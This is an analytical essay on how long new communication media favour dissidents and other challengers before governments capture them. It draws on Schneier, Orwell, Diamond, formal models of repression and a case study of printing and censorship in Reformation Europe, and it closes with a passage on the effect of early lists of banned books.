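# How long new communication technologies favour challengers before those in power capture them, and what this suggests about AI

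## The claim that those in power catch up late

New means of communication have sometimes helped dissidents, reformers and other outsiders before governments learned to restrict them or use them for their own purposes. Luther's supporters spread his teaching in print. Tunisians and Egyptians organised protests on social networks in 2011, and both countries' presidents fell. Writers on technology have generalised from such episodes that outsiders adopt a new technology quickly and those in power adopt it late, which gives outsiders a temporary advantage. If the claim is true, past cases should show roughly how long the advantage lasts. The answer bears on artificial intelligence (AI), where people still disagree about who will gain. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, dispute the common assumption that AI favours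 autocracies. Persily (2026), in *Misunderstanding AI’s Democracy Problem*, expects AI to help candidates with little money compete against well-funded rivals, but also to make disinformation cheaper for foreign intelligence services.

Two published guesses at how long the delay lasts differ about tenfold. The American security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in *The Battle for Power on the Internet* (2013) that, with online crime, "It took police a decade to catch up". James Dewar wrote in *The Information Age and the Printing Press* (1998), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, that the important effects of printing "were not seen clearly for more than 100 years".

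Neither figure is a measurement. Schneier offers no dates or data for his decade, and Dewar calls his own paper speculation, the product of four weeks' work. The figures also cover different things. Schneier's decade runs from when criminals begin to exploit online commerce to when the police can cope with them. Dewar's hundred years run from Gutenberg's press in Mainz in 1450 to when an observer could have made out what printing was doing to religion and science. He thinks the technology itself had largely settled by 1500 and the culture around it took another century or so to change. Censors could license printers before those cultural effects were clear, so the hundred years are weak evidence of how fast the authorities reacted. Dewar also expected the internet's full effects to take decades to appear, but that too is a forecast about effects rather than about the authorities' response.

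### Incumbents, challengers, windows and capture

Four terms help specify what a useful estimate would have to time. *Liberation Technology*, by the Stanford political scientist Larry Diamond (2010), includes an account of Malaysia that provides examples of three of them.

An *incumbent* is whoever already holds power over a society or market, usually a government, though a church or a dominant company also counts. The incumbent in Malaysia was the ruling coalition, Barisan Nasional, which dominated newspapers and broadcasting through ownership and monopoly practices.

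A *challenger* is a person or group outside established power who tries to change or replace it. Steven Gan and Premesh Chandran, two journalists who had opposed authoritarian rule since their student days, put about $9,000 of their own money into Malaysiakini, an online newspaper they launched in November 1999. Starting a printed newspaper would have cost many times as much.

The *window* is the period in which a new technology helps challengers more than incumbents. Malaysia's rulers tightly controlled the press but left the internet relatively free. The share of the population online rose from 15% in 2000 to 66% in 2009. In March 2008 their coalition lost its two-thirds majority in parliament for the first time since independence. By July Malaysiakini was the country's most visited news site, with about 2.5 million visitors a month.

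*Capture* is the point at which an incumbent can deny challengers the technology, or gains more from it than they do. Burma's military rulers denied it to protesters in 2007 by shutting down the country's internet during demonstrations in which thousands of Buddhist monks took part. Iran's government combined the two approaches in 2009, severely slowing the internet while searching its traffic for signs of protest.

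### Schneier's argument

Schneier starts from the premise that technology magnifies the power its users already have. He had put this more bluntly a year earlier in *IT for Oppression*, writing that the more power someone has, the more information technology can magnify it. On that premise alone, the powerful should gain the most from every invention, and from the start.

His second premise, that people adopt technology at different speeds, explains why this result is delayed. Dissidents, criminals and marginal groups have no bureaucracy, and sometimes no laws or scruples, to slow them down, so they can use a new tool almost at once. Large institutions take years to work out what to do with it. In the meantime, the tool magnifies the power of small groups but not yet that of the large institutions they face.

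Institutions then learn to use the technology too. If it multiplied both sides' strength by the same factor, the old ratio between them would return. Schneier expects outsiders to end up relatively weaker than before, because he thinks institutions use the technology more effectively once they have it. His example is Syria, where dissidents used Facebook to organise and the government used it to find out whom to arrest. According to the news report he drew on in 2012, the Syrian government lifted its long-standing ban on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in February 2011. In early May, Syrians who tried to open Facebook were shown a forged security certificate, and those who clicked past the warning gave away their passwords. Counted from the start of the uprising, the delay was only about two months.

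Schneier calls the delay a "security gap", a term he introduced in his book *Liars and Outliers*. He claims that the gap grows when there is more technology and when it changes faster, and he concludes that nimble groups should now enjoy "an increasing time period" before institutions overtake them. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a faster flow of inventions gives outsiders more openings at any one moment, but each opening might still close quickly. Institutions that have been caught out several times may also get better at adopting new tools. Only the history of successive media can show whether the gaps have lengthened.

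The ten-year figure also comes from a narrower case than the argument it is used to support. It concerns thieves, who are not challengers in the sense defined above because they want money and are not trying to replace anyone. Police forces chasing fraud and a regime fighting for survival may learn at different speeds. Schneier himself adds that cybercrime remained pervasive even as the police improved, so it is unclear what "catch up" meant.

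Schneier does not think the gap ever closes completely. He argues that people with enough skill will always find tools that evade governments and large companies, while most users accept the default settings and are not protected. An expert can leak documents or run an encrypted server, but a mass protest depends on ordinary people with ordinary phones, who may lose their advantage long before the expert does. In 2013 Schneier already judged that institutional power was winning, because surveillance had made it easier for a government to identify dissidents than for dissidents to stay anonymous.

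Four years later, in *The Quick vs. the Strong*, Schneier recast the contest as one between the quick and the strong. He argued that trends in 2017 favoured the strong because the internet was becoming more centralised. A handful of companies controlled devices, platforms and connections, and states such as Russia and China were imposing their own laws on their parts of the network. Yet he called the pattern cyclic, said newer technologies could tip the balance back within another 20 years, and described himself as "short-term pessimistic but long-term optimistic". In 2012 he had written that governments caught up "inevitably". These views are consistent if those in power permanently capture each technology, but the next one gives challengers a new opportunity.

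### Cost as the deciding factor

George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, that whom a weapon favours depends on how hard it is to make. He did not consider speed of adoption. When the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to produce, he wrote, despotism tends to follow, and when it is cheap and simple "the common people have a chance". He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. He credited the success of the American and French revolutions to the musket, which was efficient enough to win wars and simple enough to produce almost anywhere. He thought every development after the rifle had favoured the state. Five countries could wage war on the grand scale in 1939, but only three could by 1945. He thought the atomic bomb might have ended the centralised police state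 if it had been as cheap as a bicycle, but because it was expensive, it would probably entrench a few great powers.

Orwell expected exceptions to this rule. He also wrote that a simple weapon arms the weak "so long as there is no answer to it". Their advantage may therefore last only until somebody finds an answer.

Orwell also did not apply the rule to communication. In *Poetry and the Microphone*, which appeared the same year, he denied that the microphone and the transmitter were inherently dishonest. He argued that broadcasting was what it was because governments and great monopoly companies controlled all of it, and because officials had taken it over so early. Cost was part of his explanation, since he called the cinema, which he compared with radio, fantastically expensive to operate, but he gave more weight to ownership. Dewar's account of two-way radio supports him, since anyone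 could buy a transmitter in the mid-1920s, but a shortage of frequencies and government regulation kept the technology from spreading.

Other writers have come closer to claiming that communication media have a fixed tendency. Technology Liberation Front's *Ithiel de Sola Pool’s “Technologies of Freedom” Turns 30* (2013) is a tribute to the 1983 book by the communications theorist Ithiel de Sola Pool, who held that "electronic technology is conducive to freedom". He thought that only political errors could make computer networks less free than the printing press.

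### Politics as the deciding factor

Diamond expects political organisation and strategy, along with deeper social and economic forces, to decide the contest between democrats and autocrats, though he praises what "liberation technology" had already done. He uses the term for any information and communication technology that can expand political, social and economic freedom, which in 2010 meant chiefly computers, the internet and mobile phones. He is cautious because of how earlier technologies turned out. Printing helped bring about the Reformation, but it also helped build centralised states and prompted censorship. Victorians expected the telegraph to bring peace, but the bloodiest century in history followed.

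Diamond's best evidence is a comparison of China and Malaysia. When he wrote, China had more than 380 million internet users, about 29% of its people, and some fifty thousand internet police, who usually removed unwelcome material within 24 to 48 hours. Malaysia had the same technology, but its government mostly left it alone. The comparison is suggestive, though it covers only two countries and one decade. Diamond also concedes that he cannot easily separate the effect of online news in Malaysia from that of a better-educated population and a blundering government.

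Events after 2010 complicated his picture. In *How liberating is liberation technology?* (2023), the economist Simon Angus argues that describing a contest between democrats and autocrats is too simple, because it leaves out the companies that own the platforms. Facebook or Google can also be an incumbent, with commercial interests that match neither side's, and autocrats can use the tools these companies built for advertisers. Angus also cites Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, whose democracy scores for 2017 to 2021 fell in 18 of 29 countries in Europe and Eurasia and rose in six. He acknowledges that the decline could have any number of causes.

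Diamond's tone also shifted from hope to alarm within nine years. In *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, Diamond (2019) warned that social media and AI could feed a "postmodern totalitarianism", with China's surveillance projects as a vivid example. This shift is roughly what we would expect if Schneier's account is right. But scholars' mood is weak evidence about who holds power, and developments in China alone could have caused the shift.

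### How the cases could tell these views apart

If Schneier is right, challengers in a given country should be ahead with a new medium for some years, and the government should then gain a lasting advantage with the same medium, without any great change in what it costs. The dates may vary between countries, but nearly every window of challenger advantage should close. The windows should also be similar enough in length for an average to be meaningful. If he is also right that the gap is widening, the internet's window should be longer than those of older media.

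Under a rule like Orwell's, most media would give challengers no temporary lead to measure. A cheap medium such as the cassette tape would help challengers as long as it stayed cheap and nobody found a way to counter it, while an expensive one would serve the state from its first day. If someone did find a way to counter a cheap medium after ten years, Orwell and Schneier would describe the same history in different words. Expensive media show the difference between them more clearly, because Schneier would usually expect outsiders to get at least a brief lead there too.

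Diamond's thesis implies that the country matters more than the medium, so the same technology in the same years should give challengers a long window in one place and almost none in another. Dewar reports such a pattern for printing, in which the great Islamic empires suppressed the press until the nineteenth century, and censorship hurt printers in centralised Catholic countries while Dutch printers could publish science without risk. If such differences are the rule, an average across countries would not describe any one country, and a forecast for AI would have to start from the country's political system.

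These views are compatible. Governments might always catch up, but sooner where the medium is expensive or the police are strong. Challengers would then have an early advantage in almost every case, but its length would vary with cost and politics, so any single estimate of that length would need a wide margin of error.

### Why the length matters

A window gives challengers time to turn a temporary advantage into something that lasts after those in power capture the technology, such as a changed law, a won election or an organisation that can work without the tool. A decade allows time for several elections, while the few weeks between the start of the Syrian uprising and the forged certificates allowed time for very little. Large protests do not make up for the lack of a lasting gain. In Iran in June 2009, some demonstrations against the official election result apparently drew two to three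 million people, who had organised partly through Twitter, Facebook and text messages, but the government stayed in power.

A much smaller campaign in China did win a concession. In March 2003 police in Guangzhou detained Sun Zhigang, a 27-year-old who could not show a residence permit, and he died in custody after a beating. A local newspaper published its findings on 25 April, websites across the country copied the report, and citizens petitioned online against the rules that let police detain rural migrants. In June the government announced that it would close all the detention centres it ran under those rules, more than eight hundred in total. Officials later jailed the newspaper's editor and closed the website of the lawyer who defended him. In 2009, six years after the detention rules ended, they shut down the lawyer's organisation and arrested him.

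## Deciding when the challengers' advantage begins and ends

The length of a window depends on which events mark its start and end. In Syria, the ban on Facebook came years before the uprising of 2011, and the forged certificates came after the uprising had begun. If the window starts with the uprising, ending it at the ban gives a negative length, while ending it at the certificates gives about two months. Analysts have to set the rules for choosing dates before seeing the results, because otherwise they could produce almost any length.

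### Five dates for each case

For each technology in each country, a researcher should record five dates, with a range of years wherever the sources disagree.

*Availability* is the year in which people outside the government could first get the technology. The launch of a commercial service or the opening of the first press usually gives this date, even if nobody at the time wrote about the users. Counting from availability tends to make windows too long, because years can pass before anyone uses the technology for a political aim. In Malaysia, few people were online when the news site Malaysiakini appeared.

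*First large use* is the year in which challengers first used the technology to reach or organise large numbers of people. Researchers can identify it from circulation figures, police files and counts of protesters. This is the better start date, since a window is a period of actual advantage. Researchers must set a threshold for "large", such as a campaign that reached 1% of the population, before looking at the cases. The date will often be somewhat late, because small or secret uses leave few traces.

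*First legal control* is the year of the first law, decree or licensing rule aimed at the technology. This is usually the most exact of the five because legal texts carry dates, and it proves that the incumbent had noticed a threat. But where officials had no means of applying the law, a window that ends on its date will be too short. The date can also come too late, because some control happens without an order. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026), a review of research on how authoritarian governments manage information, cites a study which found that private media firms in Russia disproportionately removed advertisements carrying anti-regime messages or calls to mobilise, even without explicit state directives.

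*First working control* is the first year in which a restriction demonstrably reduced what challengers could do with the technology. Talgatova lists traces that outsiders can look for, such as deleted posts, blocked addresses, slowed connections, arrests and changes in who owns a news outlet. These show that a government is trying to restrict challengers, but to show that it succeeded, a researcher also needs the size of the challengers' audience before and after the restriction, or signs that the challengers moved to a slower or more expensive channel.

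For the internet, yearly ratings by country experts already exist for 2000 to 2025. The Digital Society Project's *DSP Codebook v8* (2026) describes these ratings, which cover separately whether a government could filter or shut down the internet and whether it did. The project strongly advises against using ratings based on three or fewer experts. It also warns that the thresholds between its categories are uncertain, so the year a country moves from one category to the next is approximate.

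The two questions can have different answers for the same country, which affects the end date. Capture means that an incumbent *can* deny challengers the technology, so a government that could cut the network but has had no reason to do so has already captured it, even though nothing visible has happened. Using working control to date the end of the window will then put it too late, perhaps by years. Brief shutdowns like Burma's in 2007 can lead to the opposite error, dating the end too early, because people may go back to using the network as before. One remedy is to count a restriction only if challengers fail to regain large-scale use within a year.

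Researchers can disagree about whether blocking happened at all. *Is Remote Measurement a Better Assessment of Internet Censorship than Expert Analysis?* defines internet censorship as any method of intentionally preventing information or services from reaching users. Researchers can look for it by testing connections remotely or by asking experts. Remote tests that a person then checks are less likely than experts to report blocking that never happened, but more likely to miss real blocking. If the two methods give different years, the researcher can record them as a range.

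*First measured gain* is the year in which evidence first shows the incumbent benefiting from the technology, through propaganda, surveillance or easier administration. Talgatova reports one such measurement, in which accounts affiliated with the regime had produced 42.5% of the trending videos on Douyin, a Chinese video platform. That figure shows the videos' reach, but not whether they changed anyone's mind. The larger difficulty is that secrecy can delay the evidence. Gunitsky (2015) notes in *Corrupting the Cyber-Commons* that allegations of paid pro-government commenters in Russia first appeared more than a decade earlier. Leaked emails describing such payments reached the Russian press only in 2012. Dating the Russian government's gain from documents would therefore place it at least seven years after the first allegations.

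A reasonable default is to date the challengers' advantage from the technology's first large-scale use until those in power have working control of it or a measured gain from it, whichever comes first. Measured gain is an imperfect sign of capture, because capture requires those in power to gain *more* than the challengers do. The first sign of a gain may come before that point, which could put the end date too early, while secrecy delays the discovery of any gain, which pushes it later. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

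The researcher should also compute a long version of the window that starts at availability and a short version that ends at the first legal control. If radio has a longer window than the telegraph under one convention but a shorter one under another, the ranking depends on the convention. If neither closing date has arrived when observation stops, the case is *right-censored*, meaning only the window's minimum length is known.

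### Control and co-optation

The two closing dates mark two kinds of capture by incumbents. *Control* means restricting the technology through licensing, bans, blocking or shutdown. *Co-optation* means using it for propaganda, surveillance or administration. Other writers make similar distinctions. Sanovich, Stukal and Tucker's *Turning the Virtual Tables* (2016) distinguishes exerting control from engaging in opinion formation. Talgatova distinguishes suppressing information from producing it, and uses "cooptation" more narrowly, for bringing nominally independent outlets and people into line through ownership, money and access.

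Surveillance is hard to classify as either control or co-optation. Talgatova treats it as a layer beneath both suppression and production, because regimes use monitoring to decide whom to punish as well as which messages to push. For dating purposes, it belongs with co-optation, since the government is using the medium. But the visible result may be an arrest, which looks like control, so researchers have to find out how the police identified the suspect. Flooding a network with distracting material is similarly hard to classify, because it drowns out opponents as a ban might, but the government does it by publishing.

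Gunitsky explains why a government might prefer co-opting social media to blocking it. He says a regime can use it to rally supporters, frame public debate, learn which grievances people hide in ordinary life, and find out what local officials conceal from the capital. The last two benefits depend on letting citizens complain, so a government that shuts the network down loses them.

Either control or co-optation can come first. In an essay for War on the Rocks (2020), Gunitsky divides internet politics since about 2000 into four stages: blocking, filtering, co-opting and flooding. Control comes first in that sequence. Syria went the other way in 2011, when officials dropped a ban shortly before the certificates appeared. Dates for control are also easier to find. Gunitsky quotes the political scientist Sheena Greitens, who suspects that scholars concentrate on control because they can observe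 it more easily than surveillance or a regime's own online activity. A history built from published sources will therefore tend to credit control with ending advantages that co-optation had already ended.

### A simple model of adoption

Schneier's argument combines the incumbent's delay and its greater resources, but he does not say how much of one offsets a given amount of the other. The model below is this report's own illustration. It uses invented numbers and covers only co-optation.

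Suppose both sides take up a new tool along the same S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. Let *t* be time in years, counted from the midpoint of the challengers' adoption, when they have reached half their eventual use. Let *r* be the growth rate, *L* the number of years by which the incumbent starts later, and *R* the incumbent's resources as a multiple of the challengers', with *R* above 1. The strength each side draws from the tool is then:

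- challengers: 1 / (1 + e^(−rt))
- incumbent: R / (1 + e^(−r(t − L)))

Setting the two equal and collecting terms gives R − 1 = e^(−rt) × (e^(rL) − R). The incumbent's advantage therefore begins at

t = ln((e^(rL) − R) / (R − 1)) / r.

The formula has no solution when e^(rL) is smaller than R, or equivalently when *rL* is below ln *R*. Both curves grow almost exponentially at first, so the incumbent's early strength is R × e^(−rL) times the challengers'. In this case that ratio exceeds 1, so the incumbent is ahead from the beginning and no window opens.

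If *R* = 5 and *r* = 1 a year, each side needs about 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual use. With a lag of four years, the incumbent overtakes the challengers 2.5 years after their midpoint. With a lag of two years, it overtakes them half a year before their midpoint. With a lag of one year, the challengers have no window, because the lag must exceed ln 5 ≈ 1.6 years.

As the lag shortens, the size of the challengers' lead shrinks even faster than its duration. The lead peaks at about half of the challengers' full strength with the four-year lag, but never reaches 4% with the two-year lag. In practice, nobody would notice a window with so small a lead.

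The S-curve has no definite starting point, so measuring a full window means choosing one. The last column of the table starts the window when challengers reach 10% of their eventual use.

| Growth rate *r* (per year) | Lag *L* (years) | When the incumbent overtakes, relative to the challengers' midpoint | Length of window from the challengers' 10% mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 years after | 4.7 years |
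| 1 | 2 | 0.5 years before | 1.7 years |
| 1 | 1 | no window | none |
| 2 | 4 | 3.3 years after | 4.4 years |
| 2 | 2 | 1.3 years after | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 years before | 0.8 years |

Schneier holds that faster change widens the gap, and the model partly supports this. If adoption doubles in speed while the lag stays at two years, the window grows from 1.7 years to 2.4. With a one-year lag, the same doubling opens a window where there was none. With a four-year lag, the result depends on where the count starts. The incumbent overtakes later when counted from the midpoint, but the whole window, counted from the 10% mark, is slightly shorter because challengers reach the midpoint sooner after that mark. As adoption becomes nearly instantaneous, the length of the window settles at the lag, *L*, so beyond some point only a longer lag can lengthen it.

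The claim fails if the lag shrinks along with everything else. When the growth rate doubles and the lag halves, every duration halves, and the 4.7-year window becomes 2.4 years. A much smaller drop in the lag is enough to cancel the challengers' gain. In the four-year case, counting from the midpoint, doubling the growth rate stops helping them once the lag falls to 3.2 years. Schneier's own essay gives a reason to expect shorter lags. He wrote in 2013 that oppressive governments were using commercial security equipment from companies such as BlueCoat and Sophos to watch and censor their citizens, and buying a finished system takes less time than inventing one.

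The model's largest omission is the incumbent's power to restrict the technology. Its incumbent can win only by learning to use the tool, but real incumbents can also confiscate presses or cut cables. Restrictions that halved the challengers' use throughout would have the same effect as doubling *R*. In the four-year case, raising *R* from 5 to 10 moves the crossing from 2.5 years after the midpoint to 1.6 years after it. A complete and lasting shutdown ends the challengers' advantage at once, whatever the lag. The model also gives both sides the same growth rate and fixed resources, and neither side reacts to the other. Two published models include such reactions, but neither is set in calendar time.

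### Why more information can help a regime

Chris Edmond's *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2013) models how citizens decide whether to rise up when they cannot tell how strong their government is. An uprising succeeds only if enough citizens join it. Each citizen receives imperfect information about the regime's ability to resist, and the regime can spend resources on propaganda that makes it look stronger than it is. The citizens are rational and know that the regime has an incentive to do this. The model has a single equilibrium, so it gives a definite prediction of what happens when the available information changes.

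The prediction depends on what kind of improvement occurs. If the number of sources stays fixed and each becomes sufficiently precise, the regime becomes harder to overthrow, because it chooses the message that the sources carry. When sources are noisy, some citizens will by chance get the impression that the regime is weak and act on it. More precise sources deliver the message to nearly everyone as the regime intended, so a modest exaggeration can discourage almost all of them at once. Knowing that governments exaggerate does not fully protect citizens. An earlier paper, *Information Revolutions and the Overthrow of Autocratic Regimes* (Edmond, 2007), concluded that even rational citizens may fail to infer how much manipulation has taken place.

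In Edmond's model, a regime becomes *easier* to overthrow as the number of information sources grows, because more information is available and manipulating it takes more effort. The exception is when information control has strong economies of scale, so that falsifying a thousand sources takes little more effort than falsifying ten. A regime facing a thousand independent newspapers needs to bribe or frighten a thousand editors, but if the same writers all publish through one platform, it needs to deal with only one company. Economies of scale arise wherever a medium has a *choke point*, a part that few people own and that officials can seize or license. The model therefore suggests recording, alongside the five dates, how many independent sources the technology created and how many owners a government would have had to pressure.

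A separate model, in the political scientist Andrew Little's *Communication Technology and Protest* (2016), shows why it also matters what citizens learn about. It distinguishes deciding whether to protest from deciding when, where and how. Making it easier to air grievances can make citizens more or less likely to protest. They may become less likely to if they expected everyone else to hate the government and discover that many do not.

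### Repression before any protest

*Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, by Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu (*International Organization*, 2021), models what happens when the same technology makes both dissent and repression easier. It focuses on *preventive repression*, meaning what a government does to stop opponents from organising in the first place, such as monitoring, censorship and tracking.

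A government and an opposition group act at the same time. The government chooses how much effort to put into preventing the group from organising, and more effort raises the chance, *S*, that it succeeds. The group chooses how much effort to put into mobilising, and more effort raises the chance, *G*, that it topples the government if prevention fails. The government therefore falls with probability (1 − *S*) × *G*. Effort takes resources, and better technology reduces the resources both sides need for additional effort.

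The government represses more when it expects more dissent, but the group tries less when it expects more repression, because its effort is more likely to fail. Better technology therefore always raises preventive repression in equilibrium, since it makes repression easier and increases the threat of dissent. Its effect on the group's effort can go either way, because organising becomes easier but less likely to succeed.

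In their worked example, *S* and *G* equal the effort each side makes, and the cost of effort rises with its square and falls with the level of technology, *k*. The government's best choice of effort is *k* times the group's, and the group's best choice is *k* times the chance that prevention fails. Together, these give a probability of downfall of k / (1 + k²)², which rises to a peak of 32% at *k* = √(1/3), or about 0.58, then falls to 25% at *k* = 1 and 8% at *k* = 2.

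Dragu and Lupu describe the peak as the point beyond which fear of repression leads the group to reduce its effort. But in their example, the group starts reducing its effort only at *k* = 1. As *k* rises from 0.58 to 1, the group's chance of success falls even though it tries harder, because the government's effort grows faster.

The same pattern appears when technology helps only the opposition. Repression still increases because the government anticipates more dissent, and the chance of downfall again rises and then falls. But the government is worse off in this version because the extra repression takes resources. Dragu and Lupu infer that it would block such a technology if it could, and would welcome one that only made repression easier. They add that when a government could block a technology but allows it, the technology probably reduces the government's risk of falling. By that reasoning,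 the people who celebrated when Syria lifted its ban had reason to worry.

Dragu and Lupu also note that activists often grasp a technology's uses before bureaucracies do. They do not work through the effects of such a delay, but their formulas allow for one. Suppose that, for the same effort, organising initially costs the opposition four times what prevention costs the government. The government's chance of falling is then 16%. A new technology that cuts the opposition's cost to a quarter raises that chance to 25%, which gives challengers a temporary advantage. Once the government has used the technology to cut its own cost to a quarter, the chance drops to 4%, well below the original 16%. These starting values are arbitrary, but the sequence matches Schneier's expectation that outsiders end up relatively weaker than before.

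The model is a limited guide to how long challengers keep their advantage in practice. In it, a government either stays in power or falls, so it leaves out concessions such as the closure of China's detention centres in 2003. It also assumes a single opposition group and a government that cannot win over its critics by governing better. Dragu and Lupu say that empirical work on the effects of digital technology has not settled the question, so their result rests on these assumptions.

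Dragu and Lupu warn that studying only oppositions that have already mobilised leads researchers to underestimate how well governments hold on to power, because it leaves out the groups that governments stopped early. Compiling the five dates raises the same problem. Where prevention worked, there was no first large use to record, so a list drawn from well-known protests and revolutions will miss most of the cases in which the window never opened.

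## Printing in Europe from 1450 to 1695

Printers were at work in both Germany and Spain by the 1470s. Over the next century, their presses helped religious dissenters win over dozens of German cities but did almost nothing for dissenters in Spain. Printing is a useful first case because it did not favour challengers everywhere, and because the period is long enough to show rulers failing to control a medium, then succeeding, and in England losing control again.

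Johann Gutenberg set up Europe's first press with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450, and his Bible was on sale by 1455. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) reports that 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press by 1500. It puts the number of books printed by then at nearly eight million, while *Challenges to Authority, Burdens of Legitimization* (Kertcher and Margalit 2005) gives 20 million. Book prices fell by 2.4% a year for more than a century after Gutenberg, according to an article by the economists Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold for the London School of Economics. At that rate, prices fall by about nine-tenths in a hundred years.

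### Orders that changed little, 1479 to 1515

Church authorities issued their first orders on printing within thirty years of Gutenberg's press. In 1479 Pope Sixtus IV authorised the rector of the University of Cologne to punish printers and sellers of heretical books. In the mid-1480s the archbishop of Mainz required scholars to approve translations into German before printing. Innocent VIII issued a bull, or papal decree, in 1487 that threatened offenders with excommunication, fines and the burning of their books. In 1501 Alexander VI sent a bull covering four German cities to the archbishop of Magdeburg. Spain's monarchs, Ferdinand and Isabella, began requiring permits to print or import books in 1502. At the Lateran Council in Rome in 1515, Leo X forbade the printing of any book without the Church's approval.

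The first legal control therefore dates from 1479, nearly four decades before challengers made any large use of the press. If that control counts as capture, capture came before the period that favoured challengers.

The orders had little effect outside Spain, partly because nobody had clear authority over printers. *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) describes rulers, bishops, universities, papal envoys and guilds all trying to regulate the trade under unclear laws. The orders also tended to condemn individual books or authors, and booksellers and inspectors had no general list to consult. Spain was more centralised. Bishops there issued the permits, and the Spanish Inquisition, a Church court founded in 1478 at the king's request, later took charge of censorship.

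The popes also had little reason to be strict, since the Church was one of the printers' biggest early customers. According to Rubin, the Church had printers produce ordinances, devotional works, indulgences (certificates that reduced the punishment due for sins) and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks.

Kertcher and Margalit write that the Church took 75 years to organise its censorship. Counting from Gutenberg's press, that would be about 1525, decades after the first papal censorship orders and decades before the first papal list of banned books. They also describe the decree of 1515 as a response to Protestant ideas, although Martin Luther did not publish his criticisms of the Church until 1517.

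### What printing gave Luther's supporters

Luther, a professor at Wittenberg in Saxony, circulated his 95 theses against Church abuses in October 1517, and printers in several cities soon reproduced them. By 1520 he had written 30 publications, which sold more than 300,000 copies in total. His supporters' pamphlets were usually about eight pages long, so they were cheap, easy to hide and short enough to read aloud to people who could not read. Challengers therefore first used print on a large scale between 1517 and 1520.

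Kertcher and Margalit compare Luther with Jan Hus, a Bohemian preacher who made similar criticisms before the printing press and whom the Church burned at the stake in 1415. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Hus's followers held much of Bohemia for years after his death without a press, and Luther had a powerful protector in the ruler of Saxony.

Rubin tested the link by recording which cities had a press by 1500 and which were Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. Printers settled in large cities, which differed from small ones in many other ways, so he adjusted for population, the presence of a university or bishop, access to water, distance from Wittenberg and several other features. After these adjustments, a city with an early press was 9.4 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560 and 11.0 points more likely by 1600. He found no clear effect for 1530, which is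 odd if pamphlets mattered most at the beginning of the Reformation.

Rubin suspected that some of the effect of printing was hidden, because clergy bought books, so places with many clergy attracted printers but also tended to resist Luther. He therefore used each city's distance from Mainz as an *instrument*, meaning something that affects a city's religion only through whether it had a press. Gutenberg's former apprentices and partners kept the metal alloys for casting type secret, so printing spread outward from Mainz in rough circles. When Rubin used only the differences in printing that distance from Mainz could explain, the effect of an early press rose to 52.1 points for 1530, 43.6 for 1560 and 28.7 for 1600. The version published two years later, *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014), gives an effect of at least 29 points by 1600.

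With both methods, Rubin finds that early presses helped Protestants by 1560 and 1600, but his second estimate for 1560 is more than four times the first. The larger estimates depend on the assumption that distance from Mainz affected religion only through printing. Rubin offers some support for this, since distance did not predict which cities had a bishop or had been growing faster before the Reformation, but no test can rule out every other influence. His estimates also leave out Spain, Italy and England, where all the cities in his data had the same religion, so they describe places where the choice of religion was still open, mostly in the German lands.

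In *New media and competition* (2019), Dittmar and Seabold classified religious publications as Protestant or Catholic by the wording of their titles, which were often long enough to summarise the contents. They found that Protestant ideas spread further in German-speaking cities where several printers were competing just before Luther's theses appeared. Their earlier paper, *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), had found the same pattern. One likely reason is that official city printers avoided Luther's works for fear of losing the council's orders, while printers without such orders had less to lose.

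Dittmar and Seabold tested whether competition was simply stronger in cities that were already open to new ideas. They used the deaths of printers, which changed the number of competing firms for reasons unrelated to a city's religious views, and the relationship between competition and the spread of Protestant ideas held. They also found that cities where these ideas spread most were more likely to pass laws setting up public schools and welfare services, so Protestants there turned a temporary advantage in communication into lasting institutions.

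In *The reformation and the book* (2004), the historians Andrew Pettegree and Matthew Hall doubt that Protestants dominated the press elsewhere in Europe as they did in Germany during Luther's first years of fame.

### The bans of 1520 and 1521

Pope Leo X condemned Luther's teachings and banned his books in a bull of 1520. The next year Charles V, emperor of the Holy Roman Empire, issued the Edict of Worms, which banned reading or owning Luther's books. The Empire was a federation of largely self-governing states centred on Germany, so Charles needed local rulers to enforce the edict. Many refused, because Luther's movement gave them a chance to resist both the pope and the emperor. Of the 65 cities that answered directly to the emperor, 50 accepted the Reformation at least for a time.

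The structure of the trade made enforcement even harder. Books were expensive to transport, so a popular pamphlet usually spread when printers in other towns copied it, and closing one shop stopped only one edition. Edmond's model would also predict a weaker regime with so many independent sources. Becker and colleagues find that authors whom the Church eventually banned wrote around 60% of the books printed in the Empire's Protestant cities from about 1517 until 1550.

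Successful reformers became incumbents. From 1525, territories across the Empire issued ordinances against the Anabaptists, a radical movement that both Catholics and Protestants persecuted. After Basel adopted a printers' ordinance in 1553, at least 24 more followed in cities under the emperor's direct authority, according to the online archive Primary Sources on Copyright, and many contained rules on censorship. Lutherans in those cities had won and no longer needed the advantage that printing gave challengers, while the Anabaptists lost that advantage within a few years.

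### Lists of forbidden books

Catholic authorities had more success once they began to publish systematic lists of banned books and authors. The University of Paris issued the first formal list, or *index*, in 1544. The University of Louvain followed in 1546 on the emperor's instructions, and the Portuguese Inquisition in 1547. Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman index in 1559. It condemned about 1,000 works, more than half of which contained nothing against religion and were listed only because of their authors.

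Becker and colleagues measured how the lists affected printing by matching the names on them to a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe up to 1650. For each list, they recorded whether each city within 500 km printed each author in a given decade. They then compared the change in printing of listed authors with the change for unlisted authors. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, removes influences that affected both groups alike, such as readers losing interest in older books.

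Before 1544, the average chance that a city near Paris printed a given listed author in a given decade was 2.3%. After the 1544 list appeared, that chance fell by 1.5 percentage points relative to unlisted authors, a drop of about two-thirds. The Louvain list cut the equivalent figure by about half.

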